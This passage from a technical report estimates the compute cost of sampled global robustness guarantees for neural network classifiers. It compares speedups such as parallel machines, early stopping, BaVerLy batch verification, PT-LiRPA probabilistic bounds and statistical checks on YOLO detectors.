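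Starting the program also takes time. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues measured an overhead of 5.6 seconds per problem for α,β-CROWN. Restarting it for every input would add two days for the smaller sample and 64 days for the larger one. Loading the network once would avoid most of this delay, and the organisers list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future contests.

The test-set runs used the verifier's standard configuration, and better settings could reduce the compute needed. Kaulen and colleagues also used the standard configuration in their study of certified training, to avoid favouring any training method, but they note that careful tuning is crucial for strong results. Someone who plans to check tens of thousands of inputs on one network has more reason to tune.

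After 52 days, about 4,530 of the 31,635 inputs would still be unresolved, and each would count as a failure. The user could then claim robustness at 2/255 only for predictions more confident than the most confident failure, and only if enough of the sample lies above that level. Otherwise, the user could only estimate the share of robust inputs from the sample.

### What each saving gives up

The next table shows how different changes would affect the 52 days.

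| Change | Time on timeouts | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 52 machines instead of one | 1 day each | Nothing in the guarantee, and the total computation is the same |
| Limit of 100 s, if 20% of inputs then stay unresolved | 7 days | More inputs count as failures |
| Stopping hopeless runs early | about 15 days | A few inputs that the verifier would have solved |
| η raised from 0.0025 to 0.01 | 12 days | The limit on exceptions rises from 5% to 20% |
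| 100 confidence thresholds fixed in advance | 7 days | The claim covers only those thresholds |

The checks are independent, so running them on parallel machines does not weaken the guarantee. With a hundred machines, the timeouts for the larger sample would take about 16 days instead of 4.5 years.

The 20% in the second row is an assumption, because the results for the wide network don't include the share of inputs unresolved after 100 seconds. Even if every input ran for the full 100 seconds, the total would be 37 days.

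The third row assumes that early stopping cuts the running time to 28% of the original, as Kaulen and colleagues found on ResNet 2B. Across all benchmarks, among inputs still running after ten seconds, their classifier identified an average of 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable runs. To train it on a new network, the user could run the first 1,000 inputs to the full time limit, with less than two days spent on timeouts. The classifier could then shorten the other 30,635 runs.

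Raising η to 0.01 reduces the sample to about 7,040 inputs. The user can keep the limit on exceptions at 5% by also raising p_min to 0.2, but the claim then covers only confidence thresholds that at least 20% of inputs reach. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the sample by only 9%.

### Spending time on the inputs that matter

A sampled guarantee can use different checks and time limits for different inputs. The theorem can be applied to the true critical radii, which do not depend on how they are measured. A sound verifier never overstates these radii, so errors in the lookup table can only make the guarantee more conservative. The user can therefore choose how long to spend on an input after seeing the results for others.

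This flexibility can save many queries, because most inputs don't affect the lookup table. Suppose the user goes through the sample from the most to the least confident prediction and keeps track of the smallest radius so far. The user first queries the verifier at that radius for the next input. If the verifier proves robustness, the table stays the same and that one query is enough. The user needs to search for a smaller radius only if the proof fails.

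A six-step search for each of 31,635 inputs takes 189,810 queries. Checking each input first at the smallest radius found so far would take little more than one query per input, because the tables in the experiments had at most 60 steps and each step corresponds to a new smallest radius. The queries also become easier as the smallest radius falls, because bound propagation often succeeds at small radii without branching, but a guarantee at a very small radius may not be useful.

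A user could also start with a quick incomplete verifier, then run a complete one only on the inputs that set the table's entries. Proving a larger radius for one of these inputs raises its entry, up to the radius proven for the next least robust input. The guarantee holds throughout, so the user can stop at any time. Blohm and colleagues did not try this, and how far it would raise the radii is unknown.

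For inputs that need a search, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to reuse work from one query in the next. A conflict is a combination of neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out. If no counterexample in a large box produces that combination, none in a smaller box around the same image does either, so a query at a smaller radius can skip it. When a query finds a counterexample, the search also lowers its upper limit to the counterexample's distance, which may be well below the radius it tried, and neither step changes the guarantee.

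### Verifying similar inputs together

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* introduces BaVerLy, a complete verifier that checks groups of similar inputs together. Merging their boxes at the input would not work, because even similar images are too far apart. The closest pair of MNIST test images has an L∞ distance of 0.33, much larger than a typical radius. A region covering both boxes would contain many images that belong to neither, some of which would probably be counterexamples.

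BaVerLy merges the boxes at a later layer, where the network's internal values for images of the same class tend to be closer. It works as follows:

1. Group images of the same predicted class that activate similar sets of neurons.
2. Analyse each box separately up to a chosen layer.
3. Merge the results and verify the rest of the network once for the whole group, using mixed-integer programming.
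4. If the proof succeeds, every input in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one input that may not be robust. BaVerLy checks that input separately and continues with the others.

Larger groups require fewer proofs, but those proofs fail more often, and merging dissimilar inputs creates more unstable neurons. BaVerLy therefore adjusts the group size as it runs, based on which sizes save the most time. This adjustment alone made it 2.5 times as fast.

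On digit and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking inputs one by one. In the best case, it was 4.1 times as fast and cut the total from 24 hours to six. BaVerLy still gives an exact answer for every input, so using it would not weaken a sampled guarantee. The average speedup would reduce the 52 days to about 23, but it was measured against one-by-one checks by mixed-integer programming, so it may not carry over to α,β-CROWN.

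The samples Blohm and colleagues used might suit this method well. They drew 989,534 inputs from at most 12,000 images, so each image appears at least 80 times on average, with different noise each time. Two noisy copies of an image typically differ by about 0.15 at the pixel where they differ most, which is less than half the distance between the closest pair of MNIST test images.

### Estimating the neurons' limits from random points

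*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces part of the proof with sampling. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random points in the box and records the smallest and largest input to each neuron. It then uses these values as the neuron's limits and computes CROWN's linear bounds as usual. The estimated limits are narrower than guaranteed ones, so the final bounds tend to be tighter.

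The paper's example is a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, whose true minimum output is −33. IBP gives a lower bound of −56. CROWN gives −42 with IBP limits for the hidden neurons, and −34.4 with limits estimated from 10,000 points, which is still below the true minimum.

Estimated limits can be too narrow, however, and then the final bound may be wrong. The paper offers two guarantees. The weaker one covers only part of the box. For a single neuron, the limits hold for at least a share R of the box with probability ψ if the number of random points n satisfies

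$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - \psi)}{\ln R}.$$

With ψ = 0.99 and R = 0.999, this comes to 4,603 points. Covering all neurons at once takes many more points. For a network with 50 neurons, the paper's extended formula gives about 426,000 per neuron.

A counterexample can lie in the uncovered 0.1% of the box, and in high dimensions this is a serious weakness. Suppose a neuron gives equal weight to all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. Its input is largest at the corner of the box where every coordinate has increased by the full radius. At a random point, increases and decreases mostly cancel. Among 10,000 random points, the largest change in the neuron's input is typically about 4% of the maximum possible change.

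The stronger guarantee is meant to cover the whole box. To obtain it, the method moves each estimated limit outward by an amount that depends on the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. This correction uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. It assumes that the extremes follow a certain type of distribution, whose shape must be estimated from the same sample. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute in advance how many points a given precision requires. Even in the two-input example, one corrected upper limit is 6.99, slightly below the true maximum of 7.

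If the stronger guarantee holds with 99% confidence for each input, using PT-LiRPA as the check weakens a sampled guarantee only slightly. PT-LiRPA would wrongly pass a non-robust input at most 1% of the time, so a limit of 0.25% on reported failures would imply a limit of about 0.2525% on non-robust inputs. However, the 99% may not be accurate for large networks.

Marzari and colleagues report radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers, and up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those from two earlier probabilistic methods. Larger radii are an improvement only if they stay below the true critical radius.

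### Testing random changes to a single input

Some networks are too large even for bound propagation. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studies YOLO, a family of networks that locate and label objects in photographs. It estimates that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for an input of 640 × 640 pixels, which has about 1.2 million coordinates.

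They therefore verify a different property, which concerns random changes to an image. An attacker might try to make the detector overlook an object. Their method shows, with confidence 1 − β, that a random change within the radius leaves the object detected with probability at least 1 − α. It first samples random changes to estimate the range of the network's outputs. It then uses a solver to check that the final step, which removes overlapping detections, keeps a correct one throughout that range. The number of samples needed for the output range is

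$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + \ln\frac{2}{\alpha}\right) + 2.$$

For α = β = 0.01, this is 1,983 runs of the network, whatever its size.

Liu and colleagues list the method of Blohm and colleagues among those whose sample size grows with the dimension of the data. The sample size in the theorem on global robustness does not grow this way, because the theorem uses only two numbers per input. The local check is the obstacle for a detector of this size.

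This kind of check, applied to every input in a sample, would give a statement with two tolerances: for all but a small share of inputs, all but a small share of random changes leave the answer unchanged. This is useful against sensor noise but offers little assurance against an attacker. For a linear classifier with equal weights on 3,072 coordinates, at least 99% of random changes leave the prediction unchanged even at 40 times the critical radius, because the changes to individual coordinates mostly cancel out.

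The statistical check can take as many network runs as an attack. With α = β = 0.01, it takes roughly the same number as a PGD attack with 1,000 steps, which needs about 2,000 runs and searches for the worst change. Unlike a failed attack, however, the statistical check establishes its weaker property with known confidence.

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li and colleagues reduce the work per input further. They apply random changes to every sampled input and record the mean and spread of the resulting margins. They run a slower method, designed to estimate very small failure probabilities, on only some of the inputs. They then fit a linear model to those results and use it to predict the failure probability for every input in the sample. This avoids most of the slow runs, but the final figure depends on how accurate the linear model is on the inputs where the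 slower method wasn't run.
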